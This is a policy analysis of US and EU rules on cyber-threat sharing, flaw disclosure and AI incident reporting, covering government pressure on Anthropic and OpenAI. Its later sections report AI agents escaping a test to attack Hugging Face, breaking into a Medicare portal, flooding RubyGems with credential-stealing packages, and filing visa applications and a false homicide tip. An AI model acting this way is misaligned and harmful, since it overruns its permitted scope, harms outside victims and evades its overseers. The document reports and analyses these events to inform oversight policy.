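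| No lawsuits over monitoring | Covers watching a network for attempts to exploit the flaw | Covers watching for hijacked agents, but probably not for chats about poisons | Covers developers and victims that monitor their own networks |
| No antitrust liability for exchanges between companies | Covers the flaw and its patch | Covers the weakness and its repair, with the same doubt about non-cyber harms | Covers technical details, but not an agreement to delay products |
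| Exemption from public-records laws | Covered | Same doubt | Covers the indicators, but perhaps not the rest of the report |
| No loss of trade secrets or legal privilege | Covered | Same doubt, and a report may reveal how the safeguards work | Covers the indicators, but internal records are doubtful |
| Limits on use by regulators | Covered | Same doubt | Weak, because the limits protect only lawful activities |

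The Act also overrides conflicting state laws. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) calls this critical to companies' confidence that sharing won't lead to costly litigation. Companies need the monitoring protection because watching a network can otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. The Act doesn't protect defensive measures that damage or enter another organisation's computers without permission, so a company isn't covered if its AI defender follows an intruder into someone else's server.

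To be protected from lawsuits, a company must share threat information for a cybersecurity purpose and remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. If it shares electronically with the federal government, it must generally use the Department of Homeland Security's channel. One exception lets a regulated company discuss a threat with its own federal regulator.

This rule complicates reporting to Gold Eagle, because the Treasury is responsible for the clearinghouse but CISA, part of Homeland Security, handles the reports. A report sent through CISA probably qualifies for protection, while a software company that emails the same file to a Treasury official may have weaker protection. Lawyers writing on Mondaq advise companies that aren't sure the Act covers them to seek other protection, such as terms in a contract for joining Gold Eagle. A contract could require the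 government to keep a report secret, but it couldn't stop a customer who never signed it from suing.

The Act lets agencies use shared information for more than the cybersecurity purposes to which Perkins Coie says they are restricted. They can also use it to investigate certain crimes, including computer fraud under section 1030 of the federal criminal code. Section 4 of the June 2026 order, in the Federal Register, tells the Attorney General to prioritise that same offence when the offender uses AI. A developer that reports a break-in by its AI agent could therefore be giving prosecutors evidence. Prosecutors would struggle to convict anyone if no person meant the agent to enter the computer, but a careful lawyer might still advise the developer to report as little as possible.

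On November 12, 2026, the President's AI task force considered ways for operators of critical infrastructure to report flaws and attacks "without fear of legal consequences", according to CNA. The 2015 Sharing Act was already supposed to remove much of that fear. The task force also discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents.

### Two lapses and three extensions

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life, and it expired on September 30, 2025, just before a government shutdown. The bill that reopened the government on November 12 revived the Act until January 30, 2026. It lapsed again for a few days until February 3, when President Trump signed a spending law that extended the Act to September 30, 2026. Wiley Rein notes that this extension applied retroactively from the original expiry date. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015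 through September 2026* (2026) confirms that Congress changed only the end date, so the Act still uses its 2015 definitions.

The third extension came in another temporary spending bill. The Senate passed the bill 90 to 6 on August 8, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs* (2026), and the House agreed in September. The Act was still in force on December 5, 2026, but was due to expire on December 11.

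Most of the argument is over how to renew the Act for longer. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The House has put a ten-year extension into its annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that section 1706 would keep the Act in force through 2035, add a definition of AI and require the government to be able to share indicators in real time. The AI definition could help settle which model weaknesses the Act covers, but only if Congress links it to the definition of an indicator.

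On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first step towards a vote on a package of temporary funding and possibly the defence bill. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reports that the parties were still negotiating, partly over money for the war with Iran. Two days later, Representative Joe Courtney predicted that temporary funding would run into March, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*. All three extensions so far came in spending bills, so another extension of a few months looks more likely than one of ten years.

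In July, several industry associations told House leaders that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally at risk" without the Act, a view they attributed to the administration, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Wiley Rein credits the Act with strengthening the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against American telephone networks. But Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) found that the Act's 2025 lapse appeared to have had a limited effect on sharing.

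Old partnerships may survive a lapse in the law more easily than a new programme would. Companies that had shared information for years had contracts, working relationships and good reason to expect a renewal. A company deciding whether to join Gold Eagle has no such history, and may hesitate to spend a year building a reporting system when the law that protects it has only days or months left.

### How agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw

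The 2015 Sharing Act also requires agencies to set up procedures for giving threat information to companies, including classified information for people with security clearances. But those procedures must protect intelligence sources and methods, so they don't oblige the NSA to reveal every flaw it knows about.

The June 2026 order does not expressly require the government to disclose software flaws it already holds. The closest clause is section 2(d), under which the clearinghouse "discovers and validates" flaws and coordinates their repair, but it doesn't require any agency to hand over flaws it was already keeping. Section 3(a) mentions sharing assessments with developers "as appropriate", but those are assessments of what AI models can do. Section 1's policy of hardening private systems favours disclosure but doesn't require anyone to act.

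The US government therefore makes the decision through an older procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" here means the competing interests of different agencies. The White House published a charter for the process in November 2017.

An agency that learns of a new flaw the public doesn't know about submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The NSA runs the secretariat, which has one business day to notify the other agencies. They have five business days to respond and, if they disagree, another seven to try to reach a consensus. Unresolved cases go to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly and votes if it can't agree. An agency that disputes the result can take it to the National Security Council. If the decision is to disclose, the software's maker should normally hear about the flaw within seven business days. If the decision is to keep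 the flaw secret, the Board reconsiders that decision every year.

The charter gives seats on the Board to the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, along with the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the Office of Management and Budget. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department. The members weigh four sets of interests:

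- **Defence:** how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch
- **Intelligence, policing and military operations:** how useful the flaw is, and whether agencies could get the same result another way
- **Commerce:** how companies would react if they learned that the government had known
- **Foreign relations:** how allies and other countries would react

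The Board can also choose an option between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret. For example, it can have an agency publish advice that reduces the danger without revealing the flaw, or it can limit how the government uses the flaw.

Agencies can skip the usual review for flaws that outside researchers report and that are meant to be disclosed quickly, which is why CISA's disclosure programme is exempt. Badly chosen settings and misuse of a product's ordinary features don't count as flaws, which may also exclude many jailbreaks. Agreements with private companies or foreign governments can also restrict what agencies disclose.

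That last exception could become important because developers are expected to set nondisclosure requirements when they give the government a model under the June 2026 order. If the NSA used an unreleased model to find a flaw in another company's browser, an agreement that treats all of the model's output as the developer's confidential information could prevent the agency from warning the browser's maker. A clause that allows disclosure of flaws in other companies' products would solve this, but the framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether it contains one.

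The process was also designed for far fewer flaws. The Director of National Intelligence reported that agencies disclosed 39 through it in 2023, whereas Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious ones in about a month. The Board meets monthly, so it can't weigh thousands of flaws one at a time. Agencies could disclose AI-discovered flaws by default and reserve the Board's time for the few they want to keep secret. This would fit the charter, which already presumes that disclosure is usually in the national interest.

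### The NSA as defender and attacker

The NSA protects classified American networks and breaks into foreign ones, often using the same kinds of flaw that it defends against. Supporters of the combined role argue that people who attack computers know best which flaws matter and what foreign spies are using. In January 2020, for instance, the agency told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates, and Microsoft patched it. Intelligence gathered through a secret flaw can also reveal a planned attack that no patch would have stopped.

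Critics point to EternalBlue, an attack on Windows that the NSA reportedly used for about five years. After the agency learned that thieves had its tools, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The thieves published the attack in April. In May, North Korean hackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers in about 150 countries, including machines in British hospitals. Many victims hadn't installed the patch, so earlier disclosure wouldn't have saved all of them, but it would have given them years to update instead of two months.

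Much of this disagreement depends on how soon someone else will find the same flaw. If others have a 5% chance of finding it each year, it has a 77% chance of staying secret for five years. If they have a 50% chance each year, that falls to 3%. AI models raise the yearly chance of rediscovery because many groups can now run similar models over the same code. The models also make it easier for the NSA to replace a flaw, so the NSA loses less by disclosing one. Both changes make the case for disclosure stronger than it was in 2017.

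The June 2026 order strengthens the NSA's position, because the agency may get early access to the models that are best at finding flaws. The NSA is also the secretariat, which keeps the records, for the process that decides what happens to those flaws. Moving the secretariat to the National Cyber Director would put an office that doesn't break into computers in charge of the records, and the NSA's expertise would still be available.

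### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A recent case involved weaknesses in mathematics rather than software errors. Websites, banks and software updates rely on public-key cryptography, which uses very hard mathematical problems to protect keys and digital signatures. According to a joint statement that OpenAI published on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic were each testing models they had not yet released when they discovered that some methods widely used online are weaker than people had thought. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

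Coordinated disclosure works badly for a mathematical weakness like this one. OpenBSD's maintainers could repair their flaw with one patch, but a weakness in a mathematical method affects every program that uses it, and replacing the method can take years. A disclosure deadline of 90 or 135 days would pass long before most users were safe.

Rumours spread before the official announcement. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thezvi traces them to November 25, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain AI companies were keeping major cryptographic discoveries secret. Four days later, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the title of an Anthropic paper. Adding random characters before hashing would have made guesses at the title much harder to test, but he hadn't done so, and someone worked it out the next morning.

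That paper, however, was about a different discovery. On November 30, Anthropic published its research on lattice cryptography, the basis of two "post-quantum" standards designed to withstand future quantum computers. Its main result was a quantum algorithm that beats earlier methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. For keys of the sizes in use, it is far slower than existing attacks. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic had shared the results with outside cryptographers and the government before publishing.

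On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director confirmed in a joint statement that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. In consultation with those companies, they assessed that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. This wording does not rule out an immediate threat to a few systems, or a widespread one later.

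The NSA sounded more alarmed in a separate notice that day, calling the discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Both statements can be true because spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. If information must stay secret for x years and its owner needs y years to replace the cryptography, an attack that arrives within x + y years will expose some of it. A hospital that must protect records for 20 years and needs five years to switch would therefore have some records exposed by any attack within 25 years.

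The agencies didn't name the affected methods, and the companies withheld their techniques and the exact dates of their discoveries. The NSA told operators of national security systems to remove several methods it doesn't approve, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies widely use. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA doesn't claim in its guidance that anyone has broken or weakened these methods. Google and Mozilla announced on December 3 that they would move away from P-256, a common method for securing websites. Their decision may suggest that P-256 is one of the weakened methods, but it doesn't confirm it.

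The agencies were right to withhold the techniques, but they kept too much back. For three days, the public couldn't tell whether the warning was about Anthropic's lattice papers. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* attributed the warning to those papers. Readers who believed that could have lost confidence in the post-quantum standards just as the NSA was urging people to adopt them. On December 5, the companies said that the weaknesses were unrelated to the papers and didn't affect the new standards. The agencies could have said so on December 2 without helping an attacker.

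Secrecy also prevents independent cryptographers from checking the official assessment. They were able to examine the lattice papers and explain why a practical attack was far away, but the public has to rely on the companies that made the withheld findings, and the agencies they told, to assess them. The findings are also worth stealing, and OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted access to them and tightened security around their most capable models. The companies defend the research by arguing that others could make the same discoveries and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time.

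The agencies' proposed remedy is Executive Order 14412, "Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks", which Trump signed in June 2026 to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. Matishak and Martin report that agencies have until 2035 to finish. The most important systems must switch by 2030 for keys and by 2031 for digital signatures. Free Press Journal gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole transition, probably because it applied the earlier date to every system. The Paypers (2026) reports that the December statement set no new timetable.

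OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. They can replace software faster than a government with old equipment, but they also know what the weaknesses are, so their hurry suggests that other organisations shouldn't wait for the federal deadlines. The NSA's advice also supports not waiting, even though the agency could use such weaknesses to read foreign messages and would lose that advantage once its targets replaced the affected methods. In this case, it appears to have put defence first.

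## How government pressure and late disclosure affect cooperation

OpenAI and Anthropic promptly told the government about weaknesses in other people's cryptography, but AI companies have often been much slower to report break-ins by their own agents. The June 2026 order doesn't require developers to tell officials about either. But the government asking for cooperation can also restrict a company's exports or exclude it from defence work, and it did both to Anthropic in 2026.

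### The directive that took Fable 5 offline

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the June 2026 order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reports that Commerce used national security export controls. Those controls rest on acts of Congress, so they bind companies in a way the June order can't. The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export.

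Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans. A company that doesn't know its users' nationalities has almost no other way to obey such a ban. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's commentary *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises developers to consider whether they need to check nationality.

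The letter arrived at 5:21 pm without details of the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic wrote that officials had apparently learned of a jailbreak that consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. In a demonstration, the model found a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic found that other public models could do the same without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the company had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms, and none of them had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases.

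That account comes from a company defending its product, and the government had given Anthropic its evidence only verbally. But if the account is right, the prompt that led to the shutdown was one that defenders use every day.

Commerce lifted the ban in two steps. On June 26, it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). Mythos 5, the stronger hacking model, may have come back first because officials could vet a short list of defenders but not Fable 5's hundreds of millions of users. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) says the episode lasted 18 days, which runs to the date of that letter. De Mooy says 19, which would include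 July 1, when Anthropic began restoring access.

MeriTalk reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards against hacking and to cooperate more widely with officials. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". De Mooy points out that organisations that depended on the models learned without warning that a government decision could cut them off, with no published criteria and no defined way to regain access.

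Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". The June 2026 order provides no such process. Its clause against mandatory licences didn't help Anthropic, because Commerce was acting under a separate power.

### A request that OpenAI accepted

While Anthropic's models were still offline, the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The request had no legal force. A source told Axios that the offices stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

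Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model on June 24 with Lutnick, whose department had issued the directive to Anthropic twelve days earlier. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. OpenAI began its limited preview two days later. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says OpenAI was accepting a short-term step because that was the surest route to a wide release. It also says this kind of government access process shouldn't become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders.

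Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI said publicly only that it had told the government about their participation. Quartz (2026), which puts the initial number of partners at 20, reports that Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access one customer at a time. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a process in which OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback. The memo is probably the best guide, since Altman had less need to be diplomatic with his own staff, and it implies that officials could turn a customer down.

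During the preview, CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, and the company made GPT-5.6 generally available two days later. A White House official disputed that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rest entirely with the companies.

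That is legally correct, since OpenAI could have refused the request, but it behaved like a company that needed permission. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who sees existing legal powers turning into a "backdoor licensing regime". His phrase fits Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's, because Commerce used a legal power against Anthropic, whereas OpenAI complied with a request.

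OpenAI probably had motives besides fear of the same treatment. It had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, according to Axios. The company also had its own reasons for caution and had already planned more testing by human experts during the preview. The shutdown better explains why OpenAI accepted a restriction it openly disliked than why it talked to the government at all.

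De Mooy proposes a rule that would separate requests from orders. Each review would have a time limit, after which the developer could release the model. Officials could delay the release further only by invoking a specific legal power and explaining why.

### The Pentagon and the NSA

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department began before either episode and concerned how the military could use Claude, not when the company could release it. Anthropic wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The department demanded "unfettered access", according to *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* by thezvi, a fierce critic of the department. He writes that officials threatened both to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its product and to label the company a supply chain risk. These threats are hard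 to reconcile, because officials would be treating Claude as both essential to the military and unsafe for it to use.

On February 27, 2026, Trump announced that Anthropic would be removed from all federal systems, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply chain designation on X. The Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI the same day. The formal letter Anthropic received on March 4 cited section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which covers supply chain risks in the department's own purchasing.

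Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei apologises for internal memo criticising Trump* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would challenge the decision in court. He called the statute narrow and said the designation covered only the use of Claude directly within the department's contracts. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, warned against treating this as a retreat from Hegseth's much broader announcement. In a passage thezvi quotes, Ball argues that the department used the statute to its limit. For example, a software company might be unable to use Claude to maintain any code it also sells to the military.

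Amodei's statement was also conciliatory. He apologised for the tone of a leaked memo in which he had criticised Trump, and offered to keep supplying the department at nominal cost, with help from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition took. Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026) took this as a sign of duress. But Amodei might have written much the same simply because he regretted the memo, and he announced a lawsuit in the same statement.

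The NSA kept working with Anthropic during the dispute. To take part in the review under the June 2026 order, Anthropic must bring its most capable models to the NSA, whose parent department has called the company a security risk. The engineers on both sides may work well together, but their superiors could end the arrangement at any time.

The dispute was still unsettled in October, when Anthropic described the legal proceedings and the risks they pose to its business in a registration statement for a planned share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*.

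### Break-ins that came to light late

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, the attack ran from July 11 to 13, and the company found on July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had made the attack public four days earlier, on July 16.

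Another case took far longer to reach the authorities. An AI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 18, and the government received a report 84 days later, on September 10.

CNA reports that OpenAI and other companies went on to disclose a series of break-ins, often weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

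A long delay can mean that the developer didn't notice the break-in, or that it noticed and didn't tell anyone, and the two problems need different remedies. Suppose a rule requires notice within three days of discovery. If a developer would otherwise take 80 days to discover a break-in and four more to report it, the rule would save one day. If it would take four days to discover the break-in and 80 more to report it, the rule would save 77. The two Medicare dates are consistent with either explanation. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its own agents, and only better monitoring could have shortened that time.

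Late detection also lets a fault do more damage. During tests at Anthropic, a model filed 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. It also sent Philadelphia authorities a made-up report of a homicide, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Officials hadn't processed any of the applications when the activity was discovered. If Anthropic had noticed the May application and traced its cause, it might have prevented the rest. Other developers could also have checked their own tests for the same fault.

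Companies have a fair reason to want time before they report. Early accounts of a break-in are often wrong, and a developer may need days to work out whether its agent copied any data. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would address this, because a hospital or government office can start changing passwords and looking for damage before it has a complete explanation.

### The September accord

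Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes his AI business. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* describe four layers of oversight that each company promised to set up:

- technical controls that monitor models during training and use for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or help with biological and chemical weapons, and stop them from entering computer systems in unintended ways
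- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same things
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from both and makes sure the company acts on them

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves".

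The companies had no deadlines until December 3, when they and the leaders of the President's AI task force agreed on dates for what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls four central goals. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor. It must also announce a roadmap and timetable for its technical controls, according to TNOnline's Brazilian report *EUA* (2026). By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls. They "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

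With these dates, the auditors would start up to a month before minimum standards existed. They could use that month to learn how each company works, but any early verdict would mean little. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or test method, so two companies could both pass after very different checks. The companies plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so they will help write the standards that their own auditors apply. Companies also pay their own financial auditors, but unlike auditors under the accord, financial auditors work to outside standards and can face legal penalties for signing false accounts.

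The first layer responds directly to the summer's break-ins, but none of the four layers requires a company to tell the government or the victim when its controls fail. Even if an auditor reported a case like the Medicare one to the board, the Australian government might still wait 84 days to hear about it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Trump announced on October 4, became responsible for reporting incidents to the government. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), would head it. Clayton chairs the group, and Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, also lead it.

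The group acted before its first official meeting. After learning of the visa applications, it told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately, according to Semafor's Ashley Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Two weeks earlier, the same companies had signed an agreement to police themselves.

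At the official meeting on October 15, the group adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. The group also commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of AI models. Stan, citing Bloomberg, reports that the members discussed no new laws or rules. The warning about late notice therefore carries no published deadline or penalty, although after June no developer would assume that the government can't hurt it.

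Michael is building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. In November he reported progress on the national reporting standards, which would have to define an incident and specify whether the reporting deadline runs from the event or from its discovery. Developers would also want to know which officials will read their reports and what those officials may do with them.

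The last point is awkward because the officials in charge include Michael, who works for the department that labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Ferguson, whose agency investigates companies and takes them to court. A developer's report of a break-in could therefore become evidence against it, and the 2015 Sharing Act doesn't remove that risk. The group has discussed easing such fears for operators of critical infrastructure, but the published account of its November meeting mentions only standards in connection with AI developers.

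### Compliance and candour

Government pressure did change how companies acted. Anthropic obeyed the directive the day it arrived, then agreed to stronger safeguards and closer cooperation. OpenAI delayed a general release and let officials vet its customers. De Mooy thinks developers probably calculate that resisting would hurt them more than complying, and the events of June and July fit her explanation.

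But much of the testing would probably have happened without pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first agreements with CAISI in 2024, and the US government was testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before Commerce shut it down. Pressure explains the restrictions on releases better than the testing. The shutdown may even have made testing less attractive, because it happened despite Anthropic's months of cooperation with the government.

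Whether pressure also makes companies less candid is harder to establish. In its October registration statement, Anthropic warned investors that its public positions on AI could leave it "disproportionately or selectively targeted" by government bodies. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the possible consequences listed in the filing included investigations, licensing restrictions and visa actions against staff. The company's earlier experience gives this fear some basis. But lawyers try to list every possible risk in these documents, because investors can sue over an omitted one. The Hindustan Times adds that the filing doesn't show that the administration has taken any visa action against Anthropic's employees.

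Both companies also continued to disagree with the government in public. Anthropic criticised the June directive within hours, and OpenAI objected to the limited preview in the announcement that launched it. In the autumn, after all three episodes, they promptly reported their cryptography findings to officials. However, those findings concerned weaknesses in other people's systems, and reporting them made the companies look responsible, whereas the late reports were about the companies' own agents.

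No public evidence links any of the delays to fear of the government. Late discovery, cautious lawyers or embarrassment could each explain them, and would exist under a friendlier administration too. But a developer that finds a jailbreak in its own product now knows that a narrow jailbreak may have been enough to take a rival's models offline.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a shutdown would cost the developer $100 million and that reporting a weakness carries a 20% risk of one. The expected cost of reporting is $20 million. If the developer stays silent, there is a 30% chance that someone else exposes the weakness, and a 50% chance that officials then order a shutdown. The expected cost of silence is 0.3 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $15 million, so the developer would expect to lose $5 million less by staying silent.

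Officials could respond by always punishing silence. That would raise its expected cost to $30 million, and the developer would do better to report. But if the chance of exposure were only 10%, even certain punishment would make silence cost just $10 million, and the developer would still stay silent. Officials could instead go easier on developers that report promptly. If reporting carried a 5% risk of a shutdown, its expected cost would be $5 million, and the developer would have reason to report even when nobody else was likely to find out.

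Threats should therefore work better for break-ins, which victims may notice, than for weaknesses that only the developer's staff have seen. The government needs to hear about both. Under a long-standing policy in American aviation, pilots who report their own unintentional violations within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, except for accidents and crimes. They send the reports to NASA, which can't take away their licences. The Super Intelligence Force could copy both features by promising leniency for prompt reports and directing them to an office that can't shut a company down.

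## Binding duties in Europe, China and American legislation

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the European Union's AI regulators as well as to the public. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. In the United States the report was optional, as Arnold and Llerena argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). A statute can impose a binding duty on companies and fine those that don't comply, but it applies only to what its definitions cover.

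### What the AI Act requires

The Act's strictest rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which normally means those trained with more than 10^25 operations. According to Tech Policy Press' *The EU's real AI leverage*, developers must test these models, including by attacking them, document the results so that regulators can check them, and report serious incidents.

The developer carries out these tests, not the government. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act is less strict than that, since its preamble accepts either internal or independent testing. Companies can also sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories make a firmer commitment to use outside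 evaluators, with exceptions, for example if they can't find qualified ones. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta declined, according to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT didn't break the AI Act*.

The duty to report incidents has a drafting problem, which LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains. Legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for finished AI products, then added rules for the underlying models after ChatGPT appeared and left the definition alone. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

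- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, and "property" in the definition seems to mean physical objects. Read literally, it doesn't cover an attack by hundreds of AI agents on a company's servers.

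The European Commission, which enforces these rules, tried to close the gap with guidelines that add "serious cybersecurity breaches". The Code also adds them, and gives signatories two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on July 20, so it would have had until July 25.

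Neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court, and the uncertainty may already have led companies not to report some incidents to the Commission. LawAI says OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a code library for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' login details. OpenAI hasn't said whether it told the Commission about the Australian Medicare breach.

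The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) found it unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a contained test. A Commission official told reporters that the Act applies if the model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. An internal model that OpenAI didn't intend to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. LawAI thinks the attack still qualified because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general release on July 9, also took part. A break-in by internal models alone might not qualify, even though unreleased models with their safeguards off are the most likely to cause trouble in a test.

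### The Commission's first cases

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying on September 11 that the Commission can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model in extreme cases. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

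The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to August 29. It asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and sent another set of requests to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can run its own evaluation of a model. It was still building secure test environments for this in September, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), so it may not yet be able to do all the testing the law allows.

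On November 6 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's break-ins, asking how many there had been, which models were responsible and which incidents had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

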